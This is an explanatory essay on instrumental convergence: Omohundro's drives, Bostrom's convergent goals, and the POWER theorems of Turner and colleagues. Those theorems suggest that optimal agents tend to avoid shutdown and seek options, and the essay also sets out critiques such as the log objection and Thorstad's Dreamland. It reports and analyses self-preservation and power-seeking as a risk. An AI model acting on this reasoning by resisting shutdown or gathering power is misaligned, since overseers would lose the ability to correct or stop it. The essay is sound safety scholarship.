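# Crisp Instrumental Behavior Without Crisp Terminal Goals

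## Terminal goals, instrumental goals, and what it means for either to be crisp

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different ultimate goals will try to do many of the same things to achieve them, such as stay in operation, acquire resources and keep their options open. The claim matters mainly because it might let people who build or regulate a capable AI system predict what it will do, even if they don't know its ultimate goals or it has no definite ones.

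A terminal goal (much of the literature says "final goal") is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps achieve something else. For example, one person may want money to buy a house, another to endow a school, and a third to stop working at fifty. A miser who simply likes a full vault wants money terminally, so the same object can be either kind of goal, depending on why the agent values it. For most people money is a convergent instrumental goal, meaning one that serves a wide range of terminal goals. This is why a shopkeeper can predict that customers will take their change without knowing what they ultimately value.

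The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) calls an agent instrumentally rational when it takes suitable means to its ends. This standard puts few constraints on which ends to have. For example, a madman who wants nuclear war above all else and presses the button that starts one is at least coherent.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

The modern argument begins with the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Such systems will work to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

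Omohundro's standard illustration is a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. It will resist being unplugged, because it can't win games while unplugged. In the talk that accompanied the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro described intelligent systems as taking the actions most likely to achieve some goal, and added, "I don't care what the goal is." His later post, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), extends the example to money. Chess books and tutors would help the robot play better, but they cost money, so it has a reason to rob banks. That conclusion depends on the robot having no goal except winning at chess. A robot that also gave weight to the law would find the money just as useful, but would have a reason not to steal it. Omohundro accepts this, and recommends building such "prosocial" terms into a system's goals.

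Omohundro also argued that goals will become definite over time. Suppose a traveller prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She will go round in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off by her own standards, and anyone who notices can charge her for each leg of the trip. In markets and natural selection, inconsistencies that rivals already exploit put their owners at a disadvantage. Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI system would go further and look for every inconsistency it had the resources to remove, and that in the limit it would act on a single consistent set of preferences.

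If he is right, capable systems have vague goals only temporarily. But the argument is weaker than it looks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that, in the parallel argument about beliefs, an agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers, or that refuses all bets, loses little by leaving some of its beliefs incoherent. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) assumes consistent preferences in his theorems but is skeptical that optimization forces agents to have them.

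The best-known statement of instrumental convergence is in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). Bostrom paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He argued that there are at least three ways to predict a very intelligent machine, even though orthogonality seems to make it unpredictable. We might know that its designers succeeded in giving it a particular goal, or that it began as a copy of a human mind and inherited human motives. Or we might work out which means would serve almost any goal, which requires knowing virtually nothing about the machine's own goal. He expected this last method to work better on more intelligent agents, since they are more likely to notice what would help them.

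Bostrom named five convergent goals, and his discussion of each contains qualifications that later summaries tend to drop.

| Convergent goal | Why it helps | Where the reason weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that is still around later can work toward its goal | The goal does not extend into the future, or a copy could do the work |
| Goal-content integrity (keeping one's present final goals) | A future self with the same goals will serve them | Changing goals would win the trust of partners, or storing the full goal costs too much |
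| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | Good advice is available, or the improvement costs more than it returns |
| Technological perfection | Better technology gets more out of the same inputs | Development and learning costs exceed the benefit |
| Resource acquisition | Matter, energy and time serve almost any project | The agent lacks cheap means of acquisition, or rivals already hold the resources |

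His formulation of the thesis infers what agents will pursue from what would be useful to them. It says that attaining certain things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for a wide range of goals and situations, "implying" that these things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". These are different claims, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives them separate names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example of a useful means that an agent has good reason not to take. Someone ought to take a job in Alaska. He could fly there, but the fare is more than he would earn, and a merchant ship will carry him for free. The flight would achieve his end, but presumably he ought not to take it. To predict what an agent will do, then, an observer needs to know the agent's other options and the drawbacks of each by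 the agent's own standards.

### Crisp behavior and crisp goals

Here, behavior is crisp if an observer can predict it with probability near 1 in a stated situation. This standard is stricter than the usual idea of convergence, which Tarsney glosses as the claim that a rational agent with randomly generated final goals is more likely than not to pursue the thing in question. A probability of 51 percent would satisfy that claim but would be too low for the behavior to count as crisp.

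Crispness also depends on how finely we describe the behavior. Bostrom thought we could predict that an agent would pursue the convergent goals, but he warned that its particular actions could still be hard to predict, because a superintelligent agent might find methods that have not occurred to us. We can therefore make a crisp prediction about the kind of thing an agent will do ("it will not let its power supply fail") without knowing how it will do it.

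A goal is crisp if it is fixed by a single, definite ranking of outcomes. The ranking must place any two outcomes in order or rank them equally, and it must have no cycles. Crisp goals do not guarantee behavior that is crisp to an observer. For example, a bookseller who has never met a customer can't predict what she will buy, even if her tastes are definite. Instrumental convergence seems to offer the reverse, near-certain predictions about an agent whose terminal goal doesn't help the observer predict what it will do.

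A terminal goal can be of no help to an observer for two different reasons. One is that it may be *unknown*, meaning that the agent has a definite goal but the observer does not know it. A taxi driver is in this position when his passenger has an address but has not yet told him what it is. He can still predict that she would object to running out of petrol. The online article *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of a huge alien machine strung with superconducting cables. We could recognize that it was designed without knowing what it was for, because builders with many different purposes would make something like it.

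Or the goal may be *indeterminate*, meaning that no single ranking of outcomes captures it, whatever the observer knows. The traveller who circles between Memphis, New York and Chicago has no such ranking, so further questioning could not reveal one. People probably have goals of both kinds. Bostrom remarks that people often do not know precisely what their final goals are, and that those goals can be inconsistent. For learning systems, one participant in the forum discussion *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* proposes a still looser picture, in which a system has a spread of possible goals that depends strongly on the situation and shifts as the system meets new situations.

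The theorems on instrumental convergence were meant to cover agents whose goals we don't know. Tarsney models an agent's goals as a random draw to capture our ignorance of them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, likewise use a probability distribution over goals to represent prior beliefs about an agent whose goal we may not know. They add that their results also hold when we know exactly which goal the agent has. In both papers, however, each possible goal is definite.

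This limits what the theorems show directly. Averaging over possible terminal goals is reasonable when an agent has a fixed goal that we don't know, but not obviously when its goal keeps changing. An agent with changing goals might seek resources more than any other, or it might stop pursuing goals altogether, so extending the theorems to it requires a further argument.

### The tools the theorems use

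Two formal settings come up repeatedly. The simpler one is decision theory, where the agent chooses among actions that lead, with some probability, to various outcomes. A *utility function* $u$ assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. It contains a ranking of outcomes, plus information about how much better one is than another, which matters as soon as there is risk. The *expected utility* of an action $a$ is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability:

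$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, u(o).$$

Suppose one action is certain to lead to an outcome with utility 0.6, and another has an even chance of leading to an outcome with utility 1 or one with utility 0.3. The second action has expected utility $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.65$, so an expected utility maximizer chooses it. Such an agent can rank outcomes in any way. Tarsney says that the assumption of expected utility maximization concerns what it is to be instrumentally rational and leaves the content of the final goals open, though he grants that it is a substantive assumption.

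The other setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward. Its standard model is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. There is a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, and for each state and action a probability of moving to each next state. A *reward function* $R$ assigns a number to every state. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The agent collects rewards step after step, and a *discount rate* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count: a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. The value of following policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is the expected discounted total,

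$$V^{\pi}_R(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t)\right],$$

and an *optimal policy* is one that makes this total as large as possible from every state. Averaged over many reward functions, the best attainable value is also the basis of the measure of power that Turner and colleagues use.

Changing the discount rate can change the optimal policy even when the rewards stay the same. Suppose a robot can either collect a reward of 1 on the next step and then shut down for good, with no reward afterwards, or collect nothing on the next step and 0.5 on every step after that. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the single reward is worth 0.5 and the stream of rewards 0.25, so the optimal policy is to take the single reward and shut down. With $\gamma = 0.9$, they are worth 0.9 and 4.05, so the optimal policy is to stay running. Shutdown here is an *absorbing state*, one that the agent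 can never leave. The technical literature usually calls this a "terminal state", which has nothing to do with terminal goals.

The theorems treat the reward function as the agent's terminal goal. In engineering practice it is a training signal, and a system trained on it may not end up with a matching goal, or with anything that is clearly a goal. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022), a policy plans toward internally represented goals if it consistently selects behavior by predicting whether it will lead to some favored set of outcomes. Some designs have an identifiable place for such a goal. The agent PlaNet, for instance, predicts the results of many possible action sequences and scores them with a learned model of reward. Many other systems are single neural networks with no separate part for scoring outcomes, and Ngo and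 colleagues say that how much these networks plan toward goals is an important open question.

So we need to answer three questions. What do the theorems assume about the agent's goals and environment? How close to 1 are the probabilities they justify? Do the predictions still hold when the agent's goal is indeterminate, so that there is no true utility or reward function for the observer to be ignorant of?

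## Why most reward functions favor keeping options open

Turner and colleagues argue that a machine's tendency to seek power can come from the layout of its environment, whatever the machine is like inside. Some critics think that fears of power-seeking machines come from projecting human instincts onto them. Turner and colleagues treat a highly capable agent as one that follows an optimal policy. They hold the environment fixed, vary the reward function, and compare how many reward functions make each action optimal. If nearly all of them made the same action optimal, an observer could predict that action without knowing the agent's goal.

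The running example has eight states. From the start, the agent can go up, left or right, and it can never come back. Going up leads to an absorbing state, which we can think of as shutdown. Going left leads through a corridor to a pair of states, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$. The agent can stay at $\ell_1$ forever or alternate between the two, but it can't stay at $\ell_2$. Going right leads through another corridor to $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the agent can stay in either state indefinitely.

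Intuitively, the agent has the most options on the right, fewer on the left, and the fewest after shutdown. To turn this into a prediction, we need a way to measure options and a reason to think that having more of them affects what is optimal.

### Separating the environment from the goal

The first step is to describe what an agent can do without mentioning what it wants. Suppose an agent starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. Its *visit distribution* gives every state $s'$ a weight, which is the discounted number of times the agent can expect to be there:

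$$f^{\pi,s}(s') = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t = s').$$

The value of the policy is then each state's weight times its reward, added up:

$$V^{\pi}_R(s,\gamma)=\sum_{s'} f^{\pi,s}(s')\,R(s').$$

The weights depend only on the environment, the policy and the discount rate, and the rewards depend only on the goal. So we can list the visit distributions once and test any number of reward functions on them.

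For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$ the weights always add up to $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. An agent that stays at $\ell_1$ puts all 10 there, while one that starts at $\ell_1$ and alternates between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ puts about 5.3 on $\ell_1$ and 4.7 on $\ell_2$.

Each visit distribution describes one future that the agent could bring about. An agent in the shutdown state has only one future. At $\ell_1$ it has two, since it can stay or alternate. At $r_1$ it has three: it can stay, alternate, or move to $r_2$ and stay there.

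The future in which the agent alternates between $r_1$ and $r_2$ is never the single best one, because if either state has a higher reward, the agent does better by staying there. Turner and colleagues call such a future *dominated* and can ignore it in their results. But alternating between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ can be the best option. The agent can't stay at $\ell_2$, so if $\ell_2$ has a high reward and $\ell_1$ a low one, it does best by going back and forth.

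### POWER

Turner and colleagues start from a view many philosophers hold, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. A person who is tied to a chair loses power in this sense. For a given reward function, the best value attainable from a state measures how well the agent can achieve one goal from there, so the average of this value over many reward functions measures how well it can achieve goals in general.

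The plain average has two defects. It includes the reward of the state the agent is already in, which the agent can do nothing about. It also grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The definition of POWER corrects both. For a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions,

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big],$$

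where $V^*_R$ is the value of an optimal policy. Once we leave out the current step, the remaining weights add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and the fraction in front rescales this total to 1. POWER is therefore the average reward per step that the agent could get in future if it acted optimally, with later steps counting for less.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random draw, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent in the shutdown state collects that state's reward forever, and the average draw is 1/2, so POWER there is 1/2. An agent at $r_1$ can collect the higher of two rewards on every future step. The higher of two uniform draws is 2/3 on average, so POWER at $r_1$ is 2/3.

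On the left side, the agent can be in either state on the first step after $\ell_1$, so it can have the higher of the two rewards, which averages 2/3. If it went to $\ell_2$, it must return to $\ell_1$ on the second step, and if it stayed at $\ell_1$, it remains there. So the second step always yields the reward of $\ell_1$, which averages 1/2, and the pattern then repeats. Weighting the two steps by 1 and $\gamma$ gives $(2/3 + \gamma/2)/(1+\gamma)$.

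| State | Futures available | POWER | At $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Stay | $1/2$ | 0.50 |
| $\ell_1$ | Stay, or alternate | $(2/3 + \gamma/2)/(1+\gamma)$ | 0.59 |
| $r_1$ | Stay, alternate, or move to $r_2$ and stay | $2/3$ | 0.67 |

The ranking matches the intuition, but counting reachable states would give a different result. In a simple deterministic world, an older measure called information-theoretic empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent could be in after $n$ steps. By that measure, $\ell_1$ and $r_1$ are equal for every $n$, because from each one the agent could end up in either of two states. POWER is higher at $r_1$ because the agent can stay in the better state, whichever it is.

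When rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution, each additional option increases an agent's POWER, but by less than the one before. An agent that can choose among three states to stay in has a POWER of 3/4, and an agent that can choose among nine has a POWER of 9/10.

POWER also changes little between states that are easy to move between. If two states can reach each other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$, or 0.01 when $\gamma = 0.99$. A patient agent therefore loses a lot of POWER in a single step only if it can't immediately step back.

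The measure assumes that the agent knows what to do with its options. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, though it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. They define a variant for such cases that uses the best policy the agent knows about instead of the optimal one.

An action "seeks" more POWER than another if the state it leads to has at least as much POWER, on average when the outcome is random. The term only compares actions, and an action can seek POWER even if the agent places no value on power.

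### What "most" means

The figures above depend on the distribution of rewards. If we were sure that an agent got a reward of 1 for being shut down and nothing for anything else, shutdown would have the maximum POWER. So to say that the right side offers more power in general, we need a statement that doesn't depend on one choice of distribution.

Turner and colleagues get one by permuting rewards. Permuting a reward function keeps the same list of rewards but changes which state gets which. The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all functions we can make from it this way. For example, if three states have rewards 3, 2 and 1, there are six ways to assign them, so the orbit has six members. If one state out of eight has reward 1 and the others have 0, the orbit has eight members, one for each place the 1 could go. We can permute a distribution over reward functions in the same way.

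Now take two quantities that depend on the reward function, such as POWER at $r_1$ and POWER at $\ell_1$, and call them $f_1$ and $f_2$. In the orbit sense, $f_1$ is at least as large as $f_2$ for *most* reward functions if, for every reward function $R$,

$$\#\{R' \text{ in the orbit of } R : f_1(R') > f_2(R')\} \;\ge\; \#\{R' \text{ in the orbit of } R : f_1(R') < f_2(R')\}.$$

We can think of this as a vote among the members of each orbit, in which the first quantity must never lose.

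This is weaker than "most" in ordinary English, because a tie is enough. But it is also stricter in one way, since the condition has to hold in every orbit, so even an unusual list of rewards is no exception.

If a distribution draws every state's reward independently from the same source, permuting the states leaves it unchanged, so its orbit has only one member. With only one member to count, the general result means that the first quantity is at least as large as the second. So for uniform rewards, the general result gives the same ranking as the table.

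Two statements can each be true for most reward functions without both being true together for most of them. If shutdown has less POWER than $\ell_1$ for most reward functions, and $\ell_1$ has less than $r_1$ for most reward functions, it doesn't follow that both inequalities hold together for most reward functions, because the two majorities may contain different members of the orbit.

### The pairing argument

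The proof that $r_1$ never loses to $\ell_1$ uses one relabeling of the states, which swaps $\ell_1$ with $r_1$ and $\ell_2$ with $r_2$. The two futures available from $\ell_1$ then become "stay at $r_1$" and "alternate between $r_1$ and $r_2$". Both are available from $r_1$, which also has another future. In the paper's terms, the set of futures from $r_1$ contains a *copy* of the set from $\ell_1$.

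Take any reward function $R$ under which the best future from $\ell_1$ is strictly better than the best from $r_1$. Let $R'$ be the reward function we get by swapping the rewards in the same way. Write $B_\ell$ and $B_r$ for the value of the best future from each side. Then

$$B_r(R') \;\ge\; B_\ell(R) \;>\; B_r(R) \;\ge\; B_\ell(R').$$

The first inequality holds because, under $R'$, the agent at $r_1$ can do the relabeled version of whatever was best on the left under $R$, for the same reward, and might do better. The second is what we assumed about $R$. The third holds because anything the agent can do on the left has a copy on the right, which earns the same reward under $R$ as the original does under $R'$. So under $R'$ the right side is strictly better.

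Each reward function that makes the left better therefore has a partner in the same orbit that makes the right better. No two of these functions share a partner, because swapping back recovers the original, so at least as many functions in the orbit make the right better as make the left better. Turner and colleagues prove the same result for distributions over reward functions, using averages in place of single values.

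Here are two pairs, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and values rescaled as in POWER.

| Rewards at $\ell_1, \ell_2, r_1, r_2$ | Best from $\ell_1$ | Best from $r_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| The same, swapped: 0.5, 0.3, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| The same, swapped: 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

In the first pair, the swap changes which side is better. In the second, the right is better both before and after the swap, because the agent can stay at $r_2$ but not at $\ell_2$. The argument rules out any pair in which the left is better both times, and this asymmetry produces the tendency to keep options open.

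The proof assumes nothing about what the rewards represent or what sort of mind the agent has. It also doesn't show which option a particular reward function favors. If we know that an agent's reward is highest at $\ell_1$, we know it will go left, and the result only gives us information about other ways of arranging the same rewards.

### From more options to the choice of action

Proposition 6.6 in the paper generalizes the result about POWER. If the futures available from one state contain a copy of all the undominated futures available from another, then at every discount rate, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most distributions of bounded rewards. If the first state also has an undominated future outside the copy, then for every $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1, it is false that the second state has at least as much POWER as the first for most such distributions.

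That concerns only how much an agent *could* achieve. Proposition 6.9 is about which action to take. Suppose an agent is choosing between two actions, and the futures that follow the first contain a copy of the futures that follow the second. There are two conclusions, each with its own condition:

- If the agent can't return to its current state after taking the second action, the first action seeks at least as much POWER for most reward distributions.
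- If the agent can reach the states that lie beyond these two actions only by taking one of them now, the first action is optimal at least as often as the second, for most reward functions.

Both conditions hold at the start of the small environment. The swap has to include the two corridors, and then the futures on the right contain a copy of those on the left, plus others. So for most reward functions, it is optimal to go right rather than left.

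The result depends on the agent looking ahead. With $\gamma = 0$, the agent maximizes only its next reward, which it collects in one corridor or the other. If the two corridors' rewards come from the same distribution, left and right are equally likely to be optimal, and the extra options at the far end make no difference.

Turner and colleagues also mention a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase strictly reduces what the robot can do later, so the proposition suggests that optimal policies tend not to break it right away, even if the robot doesn't care about vases.

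However, the condition on copies is hard to satisfy, because every future after one action must match, step by step, a future after the other. If the corridor on the right were one state longer, the agent would have just as many options at the end but would reach them a step later. The visit weights would no longer match, and the proposition would not apply.

### Agents that care only about the long run

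Turner and colleagues avoid this difficulty by looking at agents that maximize average reward per step over an unlimited future, which is what they mean by $\gamma = 1$. This average depends only on how the agent divides its time among states in the long run, so delays and other events along the way don't affect it. In the small environment, the agent has six long-run options: it can stay in shutdown, $\ell_1$, $r_1$ or $r_2$, or alternate within one of the two pairs.

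Theorem 6.13 compares two groups of these long-run outcomes. Suppose the larger group contains a copy of the smaller, and no other undominated outcome uses any state that appears in either group. Then for most reward functions, an outcome in the larger group is optimal at least as often as one in the smaller. The second condition lets us swap the two groups without disturbing anything else. If the larger group also has an undominated outcome outside the copy, the reverse claim is false.

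This condition is easier to satisfy than proposition 6.9's, because many reinforcement learning environments have repeated parts. For instance, if a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, its long-run outcomes divide into three matching groups, one for each room.

Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to any single state in which the agent could stay forever. If the agent could reach and stay in at least one other such state, then for most reward functions, ending up somewhere other than the first state is optimal at least as often as ending up in it. If there is a third such state, the tendency is strict, meaning that the reverse claim fails.

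This corollary applies as much to the exact center of a room, where a robot could stand idle forever, as it does to shutdown. A robot that maximizes average reward tends not to end up in that spot, if only because there are many others, but it may well pass through on its way elsewhere.

Shutdown differs because it is an absorbing state, which the agent can't leave once it enters. If the agent's best long-run outcome is elsewhere, it must never enter shutdown. So when shutdown is permanent and the agent has other places to end up, policies that maximize average reward tend to avoid shutdown completely. Turner and colleagues conclude that if such an agent misbehaved, its designers might not be able to rely on switching it off, because the agent would generally stop them if it physically could.

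The video game Pac-Man illustrates the corollary. The example keeps the game's rules but drops its score, so any reward function over the game's states is possible. A ghost stands immediately to the player's left. If the player goes left, it dies, and the game enters an absorbing "game over" state that shows the final position. If it goes another way, it can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. So for most reward functions, going left is not optimal, though few of those reward functions resemble the real score.

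In this example, the corollary predicts that the player will avoid this death now, but not that it will try to survive for good. Each "game over" state shows a different final position, so many of the other outcomes are deaths too. Even a reward function that is highest for dying in the opposite corner of the maze makes it optimal to avoid this ghost. If an environment has only one "off" state, however, avoiding it does mean staying on.

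### How large the majority is

The general theorem implies only that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the reward functions in each orbit, which is too weak a bound for a crisp prediction. In simple cases, we can count the permutations exactly, and the fraction is often much larger than half.

Suppose an agent cares only about where it ends up. It can choose shutdown or any of $k$ other absorbing states, and the reward function gives each state a different value. If $k = 2$ and the rewards are 3, 2 and 1, there are six ways to assign them to the three states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of the six, so it is the best choice in one third of the assignments.

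The general case works the same way. In each permutation, exactly one of the $k+1$ absorbing states has the highest reward among them. Take a permutation in which that state is shutdown, and exchange its reward with that of another absorbing state. This gives a permutation in which the other state is best, and making the same exchange again takes us back. So there are exactly as many permutations in which shutdown is best as there are for any one of the other states. With $k+1$ states sharing the permutations equally,

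$$\text{share in which shutdown is best} = \frac{1}{k+1}, \qquad \text{share in which avoiding it is optimal} = \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

| Other absorbing states ($k$) | Avoiding shutdown is optimal in | Guarantee from the general theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% of permutations | At least 50% |
| 9 | 90% | At least 50% |
| 99 | 99% | At least 50% |

The rewards of any other states that the agent only passes through don't affect the result. The requirement that all the rewards differ matters because, if some were equal, shutdown could tie for best with another state, and an optimal agent might then choose either.

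The general theorem gives a weaker figure because its proof uses only one swap. The swap pairs each permutation in which shutdown is best with a different one in which it isn't, which guarantees only that shutdown isn't best in at least half of the permutations. But with $k$ alternatives, $k$ possible swaps give each such permutation $k$ different partners. In the original paper, Turner and colleagues left open whether having many such swaps guarantees a stronger tendency.

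In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proved that if the larger group of outcomes contains $n$ suitable copies of the smaller one, the permutations that favor the larger group outnumber the others by at least $n$ to 1. In the small environment, the agent can stay forever in three states besides shutdown ($\ell_1$, $r_1$ and $r_2$), which raises the bound from half of every orbit to three quarters. With uniform rewards, the figure is about 76 percent, slightly above the bound because alternating on the left is sometimes the best choice. Turner suggested, without calculating it, that perhaps only one in a million reward functions in Pac-Man makes it optimal to die immediately.

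So the number of alternatives determines whether the prediction is crisp. For the prediction to hold in 99 percent of permutations, the agent needs 99 other places to end up, and for 99.9 percent it needs 999. These percentages are also probabilities if each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, but designers do not normally assign rewards at random.

### Where the results stop

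Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only environments with a finite number of states, in which the agent can always see exactly which state it is in. Most real tasks are only partly observable. The theorems also apply only to optimal policies, which trained systems rarely have, even when they outperform people. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over, but they did not prove this in the paper.

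The symmetry requirements also limit the result, because chance events that vary irregularly across an environment can make it hard to find an exact copy of one group of outcomes inside another. Turner and colleagues left environments that are only "almost similar" for later work.

The results on shutdown also assume an agent with $\gamma$ equal to 1. POWER changes smoothly with the discount rate, so an action that strictly seeks more POWER at $\gamma = 1$ also does so when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. The paper does not prove that the tendencies in what is *optimal* also hold for $\gamma$ just below 1. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they write that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI agents would seek power.

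The definition of POWER does not by itself make optimal agents seek it, as an example in the paper's appendix shows. An agent can go north, to a state from which it can reach three long-run outcomes, or northeast, to a state from which it can reach only two of those three. With uniform rewards, POWER in the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1 is 3/4 after going north and 2/3 after going northeast. Yet going north is optimal with probability only 1/3, and going northeast with probability 2/3.

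The northern route helps only if the outcome it adds is the best of the three, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise, it only delays the agent in reaching an outcome that was already available. POWER is an average, so it includes the large gains that a few reward functions get from the extra outcome. The probability that an action is optimal depends only on how many reward functions make it the best choice, regardless of how much better it is than the alternatives.

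This problem does not arise when the agent comes to a fork where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. The action with more outcomes then tends both to seek POWER and to maximize average reward. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common in environments where some actions are irreversible. One example is the choice between permanent shutdown and continued operation.

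## What "most goals" assumes

The theorems count reward functions, so their results depend on which ones we count and how we weight them. Turner and colleagues conclude that most reward functions favor keeping options open by fixing a list of states, giving every arrangement of the rewards equal weight, and assuming that the agent cares about which states it reaches. Critics have challenged all three choices, and changing any one can shrink or remove the majority.

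### What counts as a different state

Whoever builds a Markov decision process chooses its states. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic argued that a trivial addition to the set of states can make the tendency to avoid shutdown disappear.

Suppose a robot chooses between button A and button B three times. If it presses A first, it switches itself off, and its later presses do nothing. If it presses B first, it stays on, and its next two presses take it to one of four final situations. The robot cares only about which of the five outcomes it reaches, and it is on in four of them, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in four fifths of the permutations of its preferences over those outcomes.

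If we add a recorder that logs every press and has no other effect, the log becomes part of the state, because it is part of the world. "Off, with AAA in the log" and "off, with AAB in the log" are then different states. There are now four ways to end up off and still four ways to end up on, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in only half of the permutations. If the rewards are independent uniform draws and the robot cares only about the long run, POWER after switching off rises from 1/2 to 4/5, the same as after staying on.

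The same thing happens in any environment that offers the same number of actions in every state. With a complete log, no two sequences of actions lead to the same state, so the states form a tree whose branches all have the same shape. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, every state then has the same POWER. The critic thought it made no sense that a logging device with no other effect could determine whether instrumental convergence applies.

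Turner accepted the mathematics but replied that our choice of states also determines which reward functions we can express. In the original model, every reward function gives the switched-off robot the same reward whatever it pressed. If we carry those reward functions over to the new model, each gives a single reward to all four "off" states, and staying on is still optimal in four fifths of the cases. But the new model also contains reward functions that depend on the log, such as one that is highest when the last useless press is B. Nearly all of the new model's reward functions are like this, and as a group they don't favor staying on.

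So both counts are correct, but they cover different collections of goals. To choose between them, we need to know whether real agents care about things like the log.

Some systems do have something like a log. The critic gave the example of a sales chatbot whose state is all the text it and the customer have written so far. If this includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window, nothing the customer does can reduce the number of different texts the chatbot could still produce, and POWER is the same in every state. Turner agreed that he would expect no convergent instrumental goals in that model. The critic added that if a world's laws are deterministic and reversible, a complete description of the present usually reveals the past, so it already contains a log.

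The objection is weaker when shutdown ends the agent's influence. Turner pointed out that a security camera is not a log in the required sense, because a destroyed robot can't affect what the camera records. The critic agreed that when an agent can lose its influence over the world, having more POWER will generally coincide with keeping that influence.

The objection is more serious for claims about resources. A robot with a million dollars and a robot with nothing may have identical motors, and so be able to make the same movements. If every sequence of movements leaves a different physical trace, and a goal can be about any trace, the two robots have equally many futures to choose from. To conclude that money helps with most goals, we have to assume that goals don't depend on most of these differences.

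### Dreamland

By choosing different states, Thorstad gets the opposite result from the same theorem. He replaces the single shutdown state in the small environment described earlier with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move between any two Dreamland states in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do by going left or right. The theorem then implies that, for most reward functions, entering Dreamland is optimal at least as often as going left or right.

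We can put numbers on this with the earlier count, in which avoiding shutdown is optimal in $k/(k+1)$ of the permutations when there are $k$ other places to end up. With $m$ harmless states in place of shutdown, the highest reward is equally likely to fall on any of the $k+m$ states, so

$$\text{share in which avoiding Dreamland is optimal} = \frac{k}{k+m}.$$

| Harmless states ($m$) | Other places to end up ($k$) | Avoiding them is optimal in |
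|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary shutdown) | 9 | 90% of permutations |
| 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 91 | 9 | 9% |
| 891 | 9 | 1% |

In the last row, the count supports a crisp prediction that the agent will retire to count sheep.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then the danger has an easy fix, because designers who can't get an agent to switch itself off could teach it about Dreamland instead. An argument that AI poses an existential risk needs a threat that is harder to remove.

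Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike, and would value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but he thinks it gives up the counting argument. If dividing shutdown into 91 states wouldn't change what the agent does, then we learned little from shutdown being a single state. We would have to ask how agents evaluate states, which the theorem doesn't address.

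We can make the second answer more precise. If we count all the states in Dreamland as one outcome because an agent's goal doesn't distinguish among them, we have to treat the other nine states in the same way, so the original odds of 9 to 1 may not return. Take a robot that cares only about whether a letter reaches its address. However many rooms it could end up in, its goal distinguishes just two outcomes, and there are two ways to rank them. The robot has to stay on to deliver the letter if it wants it to arrive, but being off will do just as well if it wants the letter not to arrive.

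So the odds depend on how many outcomes the agent's goal distinguishes on each side. To get odds of 99 to 1, we must assume that goals usually distinguish among many of the ways of staying on and few of the ways of being off. That is plausible for goals about the outside world, since a machine that counts sheep doesn't change the outside world. But it is an assumption about goals, and we can't derive it from a diagram of the environment.

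### From other possible goals to the actual agent

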